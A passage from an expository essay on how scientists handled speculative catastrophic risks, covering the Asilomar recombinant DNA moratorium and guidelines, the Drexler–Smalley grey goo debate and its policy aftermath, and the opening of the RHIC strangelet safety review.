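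The Academy turned to Berg for advice. By the time he convened a small group in April 1974, the technique had spread. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog genes into bacteria, and Berg learned of it only afterward. Scientists kept phoning Berg to ask for materials. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), he recalled that callers would describe "some kind of horror experiment" and turn out not to have thought about the risk at all.

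In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published the letter that started the moratorium. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not already have. The second joined the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids, as Mertz had planned to do. They also asked researchers not to join other animal DNA to plasmids "lightly", since it might contain hidden viral sequences. All other gene splicing could continue.

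The burden of proof for the listed experiments now lay with the researchers, although the signatories conceded that nobody had demonstrated any risk. Their request was small, however, covering only a few kinds of work and lasting only until an international meeting early the next year. Some signatories suspended their own research, including David Baltimore, who set aside his studies of polio. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, and the National Library of Medicine both report that everyone complied. Because the halt was voluntary and had no inspectors, this can only mean that no breach came to light.

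### Graded containment

The second and more famous Asilomar meeting was held from February 24 to 27, 1975, to decide whether the moratorium should end. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists.

Approving all recombinant DNA experiments would have allowed the most dangerous ones, while banning them all would have held up a great deal of harmless work. Waiting for better evidence would not have helped much either. Philippe Kourilsky, a participant quoted in *Trust in Science*, asked how anyone could find out what the hazards were "without taking a minimum of risk".

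The organizers therefore divided the question by type of experiment. They proposed that researchers plan containment as part of each experiment and match its effectiveness to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment could be physical or biological. Physical barriers, such as filters and air locks, keep bacteria away from people. Biological barriers are bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive or spread outside the laboratory.

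| Level of risk | Physical barriers (each level adds to the one above) | Biological barriers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | None specified | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth; entry for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that makes droplets | Existing bacteria and plasmids, until safer ones are available | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes |
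| Moderate | Gloves; filters on vacuum lines; air pressure lower than outside | Bacteria and plasmids with a clearly reduced ability to multiply outside | Joining the DNA of an animal virus to a plasmid |
| High | Air locks; a change of clothes and a shower; treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested bacteria and plasmids that can grow only in the laboratory | Extending the drug resistance of a more virulent human pathogen |
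| Deferred | None good enough yet | None good enough yet | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous organisms |

Biological barriers also changed what researchers had to prove. They could not show that a bacterium with a tumor gene was harmless without first making one, but before adding anything dangerous to a weakened strain, they could test whether it would die outside the laboratory. The organizers insisted on rigorous tests of this kind before anyone relied on the strain.

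If Mertz had wanted to return to her SV40 experiment in March 1975, she would have needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a bacterial strain shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory before she could put the whole virus's DNA into bacteria. Biologists were still building such strains, so she would have had to wait. If she had purified a piece of the virus's DNA and shown that it did not make cells cancerous, she could have joined it to an ordinary plasmid at once in a moderate-risk laboratory, then moved the work to a low-risk one when safer strains arrived. But if the bacteria could make something harmful, she could not have grown more than ten liters of them in any laboratory.

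Berg and colleagues asked researchers to show that their barriers were good enough for the hazard they were likely to face, not to prove that an experiment was safe. They wrote that few participants, if any, believed the method to be free from risk. Demanding zero risk would have made the moratorium permanent because, as Berg later remarked, nobody could say the risk was zero.

The weak point was the estimate of the hazard, which the organizers expected to be "difficult and intuitive at first". They called the assignments interim and wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning. The assignments may also have depended on who made them. Stanley Falkow, who helped prepare the recommendations on plasmids, thought the virologists' interests had heavily influenced the discussions, and complained that people who worked with microorganisms got the strictest prohibitions (Yi).

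### The lawyers' warning

By the last evening the participants were deadlocked. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the moratorium lifted with or without guidelines. Others disagreed about which experiments were dangerous and how much risk was tolerable.

Then a panel of lawyers spoke. Maxine Singer, one of the organizers, had assembled it, according to the Science History Institute's *Maxine Singer*. The lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable if their organisms escaped and hurt someone. One of them, Alexander Capron, told the scientists, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments." He considered that a decision for society. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), he recalled a further warning that less sympathetic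 and less informed people would step in if the scientists did not take the lead in being careful.

Berg said later that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". The organizers wrote a draft that night, and the next morning the participants debated it section by section and voted by a show of hands. Almost everyone accepted that containment was essential to every experiment, and an overwhelming majority agreed that most of the work could resume on those terms. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the document, according to Grace.

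The talk of liability made it riskier to go home without an agreement. Biologists whose bacteria made someone ill could point in court to the agreed rules they had followed, but without such rules they would have to defend their own private judgment. This gave even those who thought the danger imaginary a reason to vote yes, so the lopsided vote is poor evidence of how many biologists believed in the danger.

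It is hard to say how many votes the lawyers changed. Berg's recollection suggests many, but he and his colleagues credited the near-unanimity partly to unscheduled workshops, where participants had spent their free time designing safer bacteria and plasmids. Both probably mattered, because the workshops gave the doubters rules they could accept and the lawyers gave them a selfish reason to do so.

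### The guidelines of 1976

The National Institutes of Health adopted interim rules based on the Asilomar statement almost at once, and issued full guidelines on June 23, 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical containment level from P1 to P4 and a biological containment level from EK1 to EK3. P1 required ordinary good laboratory practice, and P4 required the equipment used to handle the deadliest known germs. EK1 required the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a strain altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required testing such a strain in animals.

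A milliliter of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so if one in 100 million survived, a spill of that size would leave about ten alive. A ten-liter spill would leave about 100,000, which is why the Asilomar participants had treated large cultures as a separate danger.

Under the guidelines, researchers no longer had to argue from first principles that an experiment was acceptable, but they had to use approved materials. In early 1977, however, a researcher in San Francisco copied rat insulin genes using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the laboratory discovered the mistake on February 4 and kept working with the bacteria for some time before destroying them.

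### Weapons, ethics and the public

When Berg presented his plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, the students argued until midnight about whether anyone should do such things at all. According to a history that Cobb quotes, Berg wished they would discuss health hazards instead. Four years later, the Asilomar meeting dealt almost entirely with health hazards. Baltimore opened it by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and the use of gene splicing in weapons.

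The biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained the same year that the meeting had given no explicit thought to the wider social and ethical implications, according to the campaign site Inf'OGM. That was a little unfair, since one session dealt with ethical and legal concerns, but the final statement is almost entirely about containment. According to *Governing Synthetic Biology*, the scholar Benjamin Hurlbut made a broader criticism in 2015, arguing that the process left the public and the law with passive roles by letting scientists define what counted as a risk.

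The organizers had chosen mainly people who did the research or planned to, along with experts on its hazards. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist whose teaching had influenced Mertz, but did not invite him after he proposed to discuss eugenics and who should control research. Science for the People, an activist group to which Signer belonged, sent a document that most participants "just read and threw away", according to Sydney Brenner, another organizer. The group also had doubts about attending. Jonathan King, a member, thought a single left-winger among so many scientists would have been walking into a trap.

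The organizers could answer such complaints by citing their aims. Berg and colleagues wrote that they had limited attendance to get an effective discussion and a frank analysis of the risks. Baltimore excluded human genetic engineering because questions of values and politics might obscure the technical ones. This is a fair defense of a four-day meeting. Laboratory design can keep bacteria from escaping, but it can't resolve objections to eugenics, and a meeting that took up both subjects might have settled neither. It is a weaker defense of leaving the public out, because people who live near a laboratory also have an interest in whether bacteria escape. Residents soon demanded a say, beginning with public hearings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976.

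The omission of weapons is harder to excuse on the grounds that they were off topic. Baltimore called gene splicing "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare". On the eve of the meeting, the working group on plasmids had written that military use was perhaps the greatest danger and asked for a treaty to prohibit it. The group wanted this in the final statement. When someone asked why it was missing, Baltimore said the organizers had left it out deliberately because participants disagreed about whether the question was practical or a philosophical one about free inquiry.

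Berg then offered a compromise, that some experiments should not be done under any containment then available. These became the deferred experiments in the published statement. The new wording replaced an objection to what people might do with the organisms with one about how well they could contain them, so a weapons laboratory with good enough containment could have complied.

Stronger wording might not have achieved much. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret program to make weapons with recombinant DNA, and it continued the program after the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had signed, came into force a month after Asilomar. In 1980 the treaty's members agreed that it covered recombinant DNA, as the working group had wanted. Baltimore has also said that natural organisms are still more promising as weapons than artificial ones (Grace). But he and the other organizers could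 not have known any of this in 1975, and Cobb notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to abandon biological weapons, was not there to advise them.

### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organizers tried to avoid repeating its exclusions by bringing in a group of younger people from around the world and putting biological weapons on the program. A participant's account from NC State also lists public engagement among the topics and describes scientists, ethicists and policy advocates asking who gets to shape the agenda for biotechnology.

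Some of those involved still thought the narrow approach had suited its time. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public that it had been completely appropriate in 1975 to put the experts in a room, because very few people did this kind of work. He has come to believe that researchers should not be the only ones with a say, and he doubts that such a meeting could happen again now that the tools are cheap and widespread. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) acknowledged the criticism about who had taken part in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, but called the guidelines that came out of Asilomar a remarkable success.

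In 1975 nearly everyone voted for one document, which the main funder of the research then turned into rules. The 2025 meeting had a broader agenda, and participants drafted separate statements called entreaties. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* explains that each needed at least 30 named supporters, or about a tenth of those attending. Twenty-seven qualified, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. This lends some support to the original organizers' view that a broad agenda makes agreement harder, although the field had also grown enormously and the participants had no moratorium to end.

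They did agree on some things. The campaign group Biosafety Now criticized the meeting in *spineless again*, but reported general support for red lines around biological weapons and "mirror life". Mirror life would consist of bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules, and these bacteria might evade human and animal immune systems. Kate Adamala, one of the scientists who had recently called for a moratorium on making such bacteria, attended the meeting.

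## Denying that the danger is possible: grey goo

Almost nobody at Asilomar claimed that gene splicing was free from risk, so the biologists argued about how to contain the risk. The most prominent critic of the grey goo warning argued instead that the feared machines could never exist.

### A machine that builds its own copies

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described an assembler, a machine that would build things out of atoms and small molecules. Freitas and Merkle (2004) reprint the passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The assembler is a box, smaller than a living cell, with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A tape reader moves the arm by following instructions encoded as bumps on a long molecule, the tape. Conveyors bring in molecules for fuel and building material, and the arm pushes each piece of material into place, where it bonds on contact. With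 the right tape, the machine could build a second box, arm and reader, and then copy the tape.

Drexler estimated that all the parts would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, and assumed a billion to be cautious. A machine that placed a million atoms a second would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly the time a bacterium needs under good conditions. The original and its copy would then build two more, and so on, so there would be 2^*n* machines after *n* rounds. After ten hours, or 36 rounds, there would be about 69 billion.

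Drexler added that the machines would together weigh a ton in less than a day. This is right if they are mostly carbon. Each would then weigh about 2 × 10^−17 kilograms, and it would take 66 rounds of copying, or a little over 18 hours, to make a ton of them.

These machines float in a bottle of prepared chemicals, and Drexler pointed out that the chemicals would soon run out. Grey goo is possible only if some machines could feed on living things in the open. Drexler thought they could, and that tough, omnivorous ones might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

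### Limits of energy, material and heat

Robert Freitas was a researcher at Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build assemblers. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), he calculated what would slow such machines down, starting with the worst case. Living things would be the machines' best food because they supply both carbon and energy, while ordinary rock has little of either. The world's living matter weighs about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, and a little under a quarter of that is carbon. If the simplest workable machine could copy itself in 100 seconds, and nothing slowed the copying, its descendants would use up all that carbon in about two hours.

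Several obstacles would slow the spread of grey goo. Machines drifting on the wind from a single spot would need about a month to reach the whole planet. This limit applies mainly to accidents, since an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut the time to 40 minutes. The machines might also run short of materials. The designs of the time called for much more sulfur than living things contain, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

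The tightest limit is heat. Taking molecules apart and rebuilding them releases energy, and the Earth can lose this energy only by radiating it into space. Freitas considered the last doubling, in which machines that have already consumed half of the living world consume the other half. The shortest time *t* in which they can do this without heating the surface above a temperature *T* is

*t* = *E* / (4π*R*²εσ*T*⁴ − *S*)

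where *E* is the waste heat from the last doubling, *R* is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and *S* is the power the Earth already receives from the Sun. Everything then depends on how much heat the machines waste.

| Waste heat per kilogram of new machine | Last doubling if the Earth warms by about 4°C | Last doubling if the surface reaches the boiling point of water |
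|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 20 months | 12 days |
| 10 megajoules | 2 months | 28 hours |
| 1 megajoule | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 megajoules | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas considered the top row the most realistic. After billions of years of evolution, plants and other living things still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Drexler had calculated that 0.1 megajoules was possible in theory, but no known design came close.

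The figure of 20 months depends on the assumption that the machines are wasteful and work slowly enough to avoid obvious notice. Faster machines would give off enough heat to be noticed, and Freitas relied on this to give people time to respond. But the warning would help only if someone were watching for it and had a way to destroy the machines.

Freitas, an insider, measured the danger of grey goo and found it smaller than others had claimed. He thought machines able to eat the living world were highly unlikely to arise by accident, because designing them would take long and deliberate effort. Even so, he asked for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that copy themselves and forage for their own materials, the one kind that could cause the danger. Computer simulations could continue. He also wanted satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots and researchers to start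 work on defenses.

### Joy's essay and the research money

Freitas was responding partly to an essay that had just made grey goo famous. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired. The essay ran to about 20,000 words. Markoff (2000) reported on it before the magazine went on sale, calling Joy "an unlikely prophet".

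Joy had read Drexler's book in the 1980s and enjoyed it, but physicists then persuaded him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 one of them, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread the book and decided that assemblers were quite likely within 20 years. The inference was weak, because a working molecular switch shows only that molecules can be parts of a circuit, not that a machine can find fuel and raw materials in a forest and copy itself. No one had built an assembler by 2020, when the 20 years ended.

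Drexler had suggested protecting the living world with defensive machines that would act as an immune system. Joy objected that these machines might themselves attack the living world, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He saw only one realistic alternative, which he called relinquishment. People should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His proposal was much broader than the Asilomar moratorium, which had covered a few kinds of experiment for some months, and it had no end date.

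Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the essay introduced many campaign groups to the danger. One of them, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. In 2002 the novelist Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about a swarm of escaped machines.

The United States had set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large research funding program, in 2000. Most of the work it funded was on new materials, finer electronics and very small particles, not assemblers. But this work was also called "nanotechnology", as Drexler's machines were, so a moratorium on nanotechnology would have stopped it too.

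Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University whose Nobel Prize gave weight to his claims about molecules, had campaigned for the initiative for years. Drexler later quoted him as saying that "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology and that the initiative should go forward. Smalley argued that nobody could ever build a self-copying machine, though he could have argued instead that his colleagues' work had no connection with such machines.

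### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley made this case in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001. He answered "never" to the question of how soon Drexler's robots would arrive, and gave two reasons.

Smalley called his first objection the fat fingers problem. Atoms close to a chemical reaction all affect one another, so a machine that inserts one atom must also control its neighbors. Smalley assumed that each atom would need its own arm. But the reaction happens in a space about a nanometer (a billionth of a meter) across, and the arms wouldn't all fit because they are made of atoms too.

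The second was the sticky fingers problem. The atoms at the tip of the arm would bond to the atom they were carrying, so the arm would often fail to release it in the right place. Smalley called both problems fundamental and unavoidable, and concluded that self-replicating mechanical robots of this size "are simply not possible in our world".

The objections were familiar to people who had followed the subject, as Finney (2001) remarked when posting extracts from the article to a mailing list. The journalist Simson Garfinkel had collected similar ones from chemists in 1990. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, he warned that a lone atom would stick to a robot arm and take a great deal of energy to remove. Groups of atoms would be easier to handle, and proteins do so all the time, but each protein can grip only one or two particular groups. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could design an arm to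 hold whatever piece it was given. This was a better objection than "fat fingers" because it was based on how real molecular machines work.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with two letters from Smalley and a second from Drexler. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced the exchange. Drexler's main answer was that assemblers "neither have nor need" such fingers. Cells already contain machines that do precise chemistry. An enzyme holds molecules in the right position to react, and a ribosome joins amino acids into proteins in the order specified by a genetic message. Neither grips every atom separately, because most atoms stay bonded to their neighbors and move with them.

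This reply refuted the fat fingers argument. Smalley had made a general claim about what precise chemistry requires, and every living cell is a counterexample. In his next letter he accepted that a machine with something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry.

Drexler also called the fingers a straw man and said he had always proposed building by positioning reactive molecules, "not by manipulating individual atoms". His complaint was only partly fair. Nobody had proposed a separate finger for every atom, but *Engines of Creation* did describe an arm that builds "atom by atom (or group by group)". A reader of the popular book could reasonably have thought that moving single atoms was part of the plan.

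The sticky fingers objection got less attention in the letters. The best reply was in a picture caption that described how a tool might deposit carbon on a surface. The tool pushes a carbon-bearing molecule into place, twists through 90 degrees to break one bond, then pulls away to break the other. If the new bonds to the surface are stronger than the remaining bond to the tool, the carbon stays behind. This reaction was a calculation, but earlier in 2003 Oyabu and colleagues at Osaka University had done something similar in an experiment. They used the tip of a microscope to pluck single silicon atoms from a surface and put atoms back, by mechanical force alone. A badly chosen tool may fail to release its atom, but stickiness doesn't make release impossible.

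### Enzymes without water

Smalley then used Drexler's own example against him, asking where a machine that relied on enzymes would get them and how it would replace damaged ones. He assumed that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that chemistry in water can't produce steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials of modern industry. He concluded that a machine that worked in water would have the weaknesses and limits of a living thing, while one that worked without it would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries". He asked Drexler what liquid he would use, or whether he really meant to do such chemistry with dry surfaces in a vacuum.

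Drexler chose the dry option, writing that his factories would contain no enzymes, living cells or swarms of roaming robots. Machinery would bring the molecules together, so they would not need to drift through a liquid until they met. Keeping them apart the rest of the time would prevent most unwanted reactions. Other groups of atoms, fixed beside the reaction site, could serve some of the functions that water serves around an enzyme. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or choose a different product to make.

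This explained where the chemistry would happen but not how much of it would work. Smalley objected in his last letter that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but seldom the one you want. He had seen no convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions would be anything but "a very, very short list". Drexler had referred him to *Nanosystems*, his technical book of 1992, and to calculations by Ralph Merkle and others. But these covered only a few reactions. A self-copying machine would need reliable reactions for every one of its parts, and neither man listed them.

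Smalley also overstated his case. He repeated that any enzyme-like tool would need a liquid, and that for known enzymes the liquid had to be water. *Is the Revolution Real?*, the Foresight Institute's defense of its co-founder Drexler, points out that chemists had shown otherwise in 1984. Many enzymes work in organic solvents, and a few act on vapors with no liquid at all. The correction is sound but gives Drexler's case little support, because cells still make those enzymes in water, and an enzyme that works in a solvent is still far from being able to build a diamond gear.

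Most of this chemistry had little bearing on the danger. Smalley asked how a machine confined to water could make a radio or a laser, but grey goo would not have to make either. Freitas had noted that a dangerous machine need only be good at copying itself. A self-copying thing built from what Smalley called "the meat and bone of biology" is an organism, and the biologists at Asilomar had taken the danger from organisms seriously. Smalley's argument counted heavily against Drexler's promise of factories that could make almost anything, but much less against the possibility of something small that multiplies and does harm.

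Drexler also moved the discussion away from the danger. He defended desktop factories rather than the free-floating replicators he had described in 1986, which left open whether the replicators could work. Neither man discussed how a machine would digest a leaf. The New Atlantis, which was sympathetic to Drexler, wrote that they seemed to be talking past each other.

Smalley ended by describing a talk he had given to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston. He had read the best 30 of the essays they wrote beforehand on why they were "nanogeeks". Nearly half of the 30 writers thought self-replicating robots were possible, and most of those were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. The children's fear was a good reason to correct the story if it was false, but not evidence against it. Smalley also argued that Drexler's failure to provide a working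 strategy showed that he implicitly agreed the idea could not work. But someone could have proposed a Moon landing in 1950 without a finished rocket design and still believed it was possible.

### Impossible, not shown possible, possible but avoidable

Smalley's position changed during the exchange, though he didn't say so. In 2001 he claimed that unavoidable problems made the machines impossible. By the end of 2003 he still said they could not be built, but his strongest point was only that nobody had shown how to build one.

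To show that a machine is impossible, a critic has to rule out every design, usually with a physical law that applies to all of them. The physicists who studied whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air came close, with a calculation that covered every temperature. Smalley ruled out only one way of holding atoms. He also had to limit his claim to mechanical devices, since bacteria are already tiny self-copying machines.

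Claiming that nobody has shown a machine to be possible takes much less evidence than claiming that it is impossible, and in 2003 the weaker claim was plainly true of the assembler. But it leaves open whether the machine is possible, and an inquiry might help to answer that. Drexler asked for an independent scientific review in both of his letters, and Smalley ignored the request in his replies.

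Others hold that the danger is physically possible but avoidable, depending on what people choose to build. Freitas took this position in 2000. Drexler took it in June 2004 in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology for the journal *Nanotechnology*. Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* reproduces part of the paper's abstract.

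Drexler and Phoenix argued that manufacturing could grow exponentially without any machine that copies itself in the wild. One small factory could make the parts of another, and the two could then make two more. Each factory would be fixed in place, run on purified chemicals and follow instructions from outside, so, like a desktop printer, it could not escape and consume a forest. Such factories would also be simpler and more efficient than free replicators, so manufacturers would have no reason to build free replicators, which Drexler and Phoenix wanted governments to prohibit.

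Journalists reported this as a retreat. The BBC's headline was "Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'". Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained about such coverage and repeated that physical law did not forbid runaway replication. He regretted the catchy name and thought "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He thought the real danger was that people and governments might deliberately misuse the technology, especially in weapons.

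The paper responds well to the fear of an accident. If useful factories don't need free replicators, nobody will release one by mishandling a useful factory. The argument is weaker against malice, because someone who wants to destroy things has a reason to build free replicators even if manufacturers don't. Drexler and Phoenix replied that ordinary weapons would be easier to make and more attractive to armies. That is probably true of armies, which want to survive the wars they start, but less obviously true of others who might want to cause destruction.

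Avoiding the danger may require bans, inspections or agreed designs. False claims that the danger is impossible can make these safeguards look pointless. Drexler had warned Smalley that such claims would fail and expose researchers to a "destructive backlash".

### From self-copying machines to small particles

Congress was considering the same question while the letters were going to press. An early version of the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, which would have given Drexler something like the review he wanted. The Senate passed the final text on November 18, 2003, and the House passed it on November 20. President George W. Bush signed it on December 3, two days after the letters appeared.

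By then the wording had changed. Under the U.S. Code, the National Research Council was to study whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, meaning that molecules arrange themselves into structures without a machine placing them. The New Atlantis pointed out that chemists had already achieved this, so nobody was asking whether it was feasible. It added that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had told a reporter that the group approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed.

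However, the Act also ordered a study of responsible development, and the topics it listed included self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. Congress had dropped the study that would have directly examined whether anyone could build such machines, but it still asked for advice on how to handle them.

The British government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. Their July 2004 report, *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies*, found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating mechanical machines of this kind were possible, and advised regulators to concentrate on more immediate problems. The lack of evidence was a reason to give the machines low priority, but it did not establish Smalley's claim that they could never be built.

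The National Research Council published a review, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006. Its committee interpreted the request about self-assembly broadly enough to include Drexler's proposals. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such manufacturing systems might eventually reach. Because both sides of the 2003 exchange had lacked evidence, the committee recommended funding experiments that could link the theory to laboratory demonstrations. This was a fair verdict, which accepted neither Smalley's claim that such systems were impossible nor Drexler's confidence in them.

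Officials heeded the warning about grey goo only by studying it, and their studies directed attention to other dangers. The British report put much more emphasis on manufactured particles less than a tenth of a micrometer across, which were already on sale in products such as sunscreen. It recommended that regulators treat a substance in this form as a new chemical, and that companies avoid releasing loose particles into the environment until researchers knew more. By the time The New Atlantis published *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, the health and environmental effects of such particles, which the essay called "low-hanging fruit", were the only issue in nanotechnology policy on which broad agreement seemed to be forming.

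Particles were easier to agree on because they existed and doctors already knew what fine dust and asbestos do to lungs. Scientists could also test the concern directly. In 2008 Poland and colleagues put carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, into the abdominal cavities of mice. Long, straight tubes caused inflammation and scarring like that from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. Smalley had spent much of his later career studying and promoting nanotubes. Binding rules followed for some uses of small particles. Since 2013, for example, the European Union has required cosmetics makers to identify such ingredients on the label.

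### Who counts as a nanotechnologist

Scholars of the dispute are more interested in how it settled the meaning of "nanotechnology" than in who was right about the chemistry. In *Bounding an Emerging Technology* (2011), the management scholar Sarah Kaplan and the historian of science Joanna Radin treat the 2003 letters as boundary work, the effort to decide what belongs to a science and who may speak for it. Drexler and Smalley both had a stake in where the boundary fell, because it affected funding, legislation and public support.

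Kaplan and Radin also attribute a large role in the dispute to the magazine, *Chemical & Engineering News*. They class it as para-scientific media, meaning outlets that are neither research journals nor general newspapers. They argue that such outlets reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposed positions by presenting the dispute as a duel. This helps explain why nobody in the exchange argued for "not shown possible", the most defensible position at the time, since a point-and-counterpoint format leaves little room for someone who says it is too early to tell.

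In *The Visioneers* (2013), the historian Patrick McCray studies people, including Drexler, who combined engineering studies with grand visions of the future and worked hard to promote them. Drexler's vision brought the field attention and young recruits, but it became a liability once governments began to spend serious money. It still helped sell the program created by the 2003 Act. During the House debate, one congressman looked forward to moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". The researchers the program funded were meanwhile distancing themselves from Drexler.

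These accounts explain why mainstream scientists wanted to exclude Drexler from their field, but they can't show that those scientists were wrong about his machines. Chemists with grants to protect could still be right about the chemistry, and the Royal Society and the National Research Council both found little evidence for assemblers.

### Molecular assembly in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described in 1986, let alone one that copies itself. Researchers have made progress on parts of the problem. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported an artificial molecular machine in which a ring moves along a thread, picks up amino acids and joins them in order. It imitates one function of a ribosome, but it works in solution, runs far more slowly and can't make another ring and thread.

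Work on dry, mechanical chemistry has also continued. In 2025 a team at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies described a method in which specially designed molecules stand on a silicon surface beneath the tip of a microscope. By moving the tip, the team could repeatedly make the molecules pull single hydrogen atoms off it. This is positional chemistry without water or enzymes, which Smalley had doubted would amount to much. But it involves only one type of reaction, carried out by a room-sized laboratory instrument under human control, so his remark about a very short list still describes the field fairly well.

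## Proving an experiment safe: particle colliders

A few years before Smalley and Drexler argued about a machine that nobody knew how to build, physicists at Brookhaven faced a similar fear about a collider. It was nearly ready to run, so they had to argue that it was safe instead of claiming that it would never exist.

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who worried that the new collider might make a black hole. Frank Wilczek, a Princeton physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied in the same issue that this was not credible. But he also mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", as Johnson quotes him, that the collisions would produce strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but he had also compared strangelets to ice-9, a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. His reply caused more alarm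 than the fear it was meant to calm, and reporters were soon asking whether the collider was safe.

Before the end of the month, the laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the disasters that people had suggested. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) concluded that evidence, theory or both "firmly excluded" all of them. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, theorists at CERN, the European laboratory that was building the Large Hadron Collider, wrote a separate paper on strangelets. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), they concluded that "beyond reasonable doubt" the Brookhaven experiments would not endanger the Earth.

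### How a strangelet could destroy the Earth

The nuclei of ordinary atoms contain two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third, heavier kind, the strange quark. Physicists can't calculate reliably whether such matter would be stable, and nobody has found any. Even if a collision made a small lump of it, called a strangelet, the lump would probably be harmless. Theorists expect strangelets to have a positive charge, and a positive strangelet would gather electrons and sit in the wall of the machine like an unusual atom.

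A negatively charged strangelet would attract a positively charged nucleus and might absorb it. The larger strangelet could then capture electrons until it was negative again and attract another nucleus. Dar and colleagues calculated that once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would fall to the center of the Earth. There it might keep growing until it consumed the planet, leaving a ball about 100 meters in radius.

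Busza and colleagues thought that each condition for this disaster was unlikely to be met. For example, strangelets are cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Using a model of how particles clump together, and assumptions that tended to overstate the risk, they estimated a chance of about 2 × 10^−35 that the collider would ever make a negatively charged strangelet of one sample type.

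That figure was not reliable enough to settle the question, because the physicists had taken a model fitted to ordinary particles and extended it to a kind of matter that no one has seen. The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson wrote in *Nature*, in a passage that Kent quotes, that the word "unlikely", "however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough". Both groups therefore looked for evidence that similar collisions had already occurred in nature.

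### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are nuclei of iron or heavier elements. They have been hitting the Moon, which has no atmosphere to stop them, for about 5 billion years. Busza and colleagues estimated that these impacts had caused some 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei above a modest energy. The Brookhaven collider would make about 2 × 10^11 collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. If such collisions could start a runaway reaction, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

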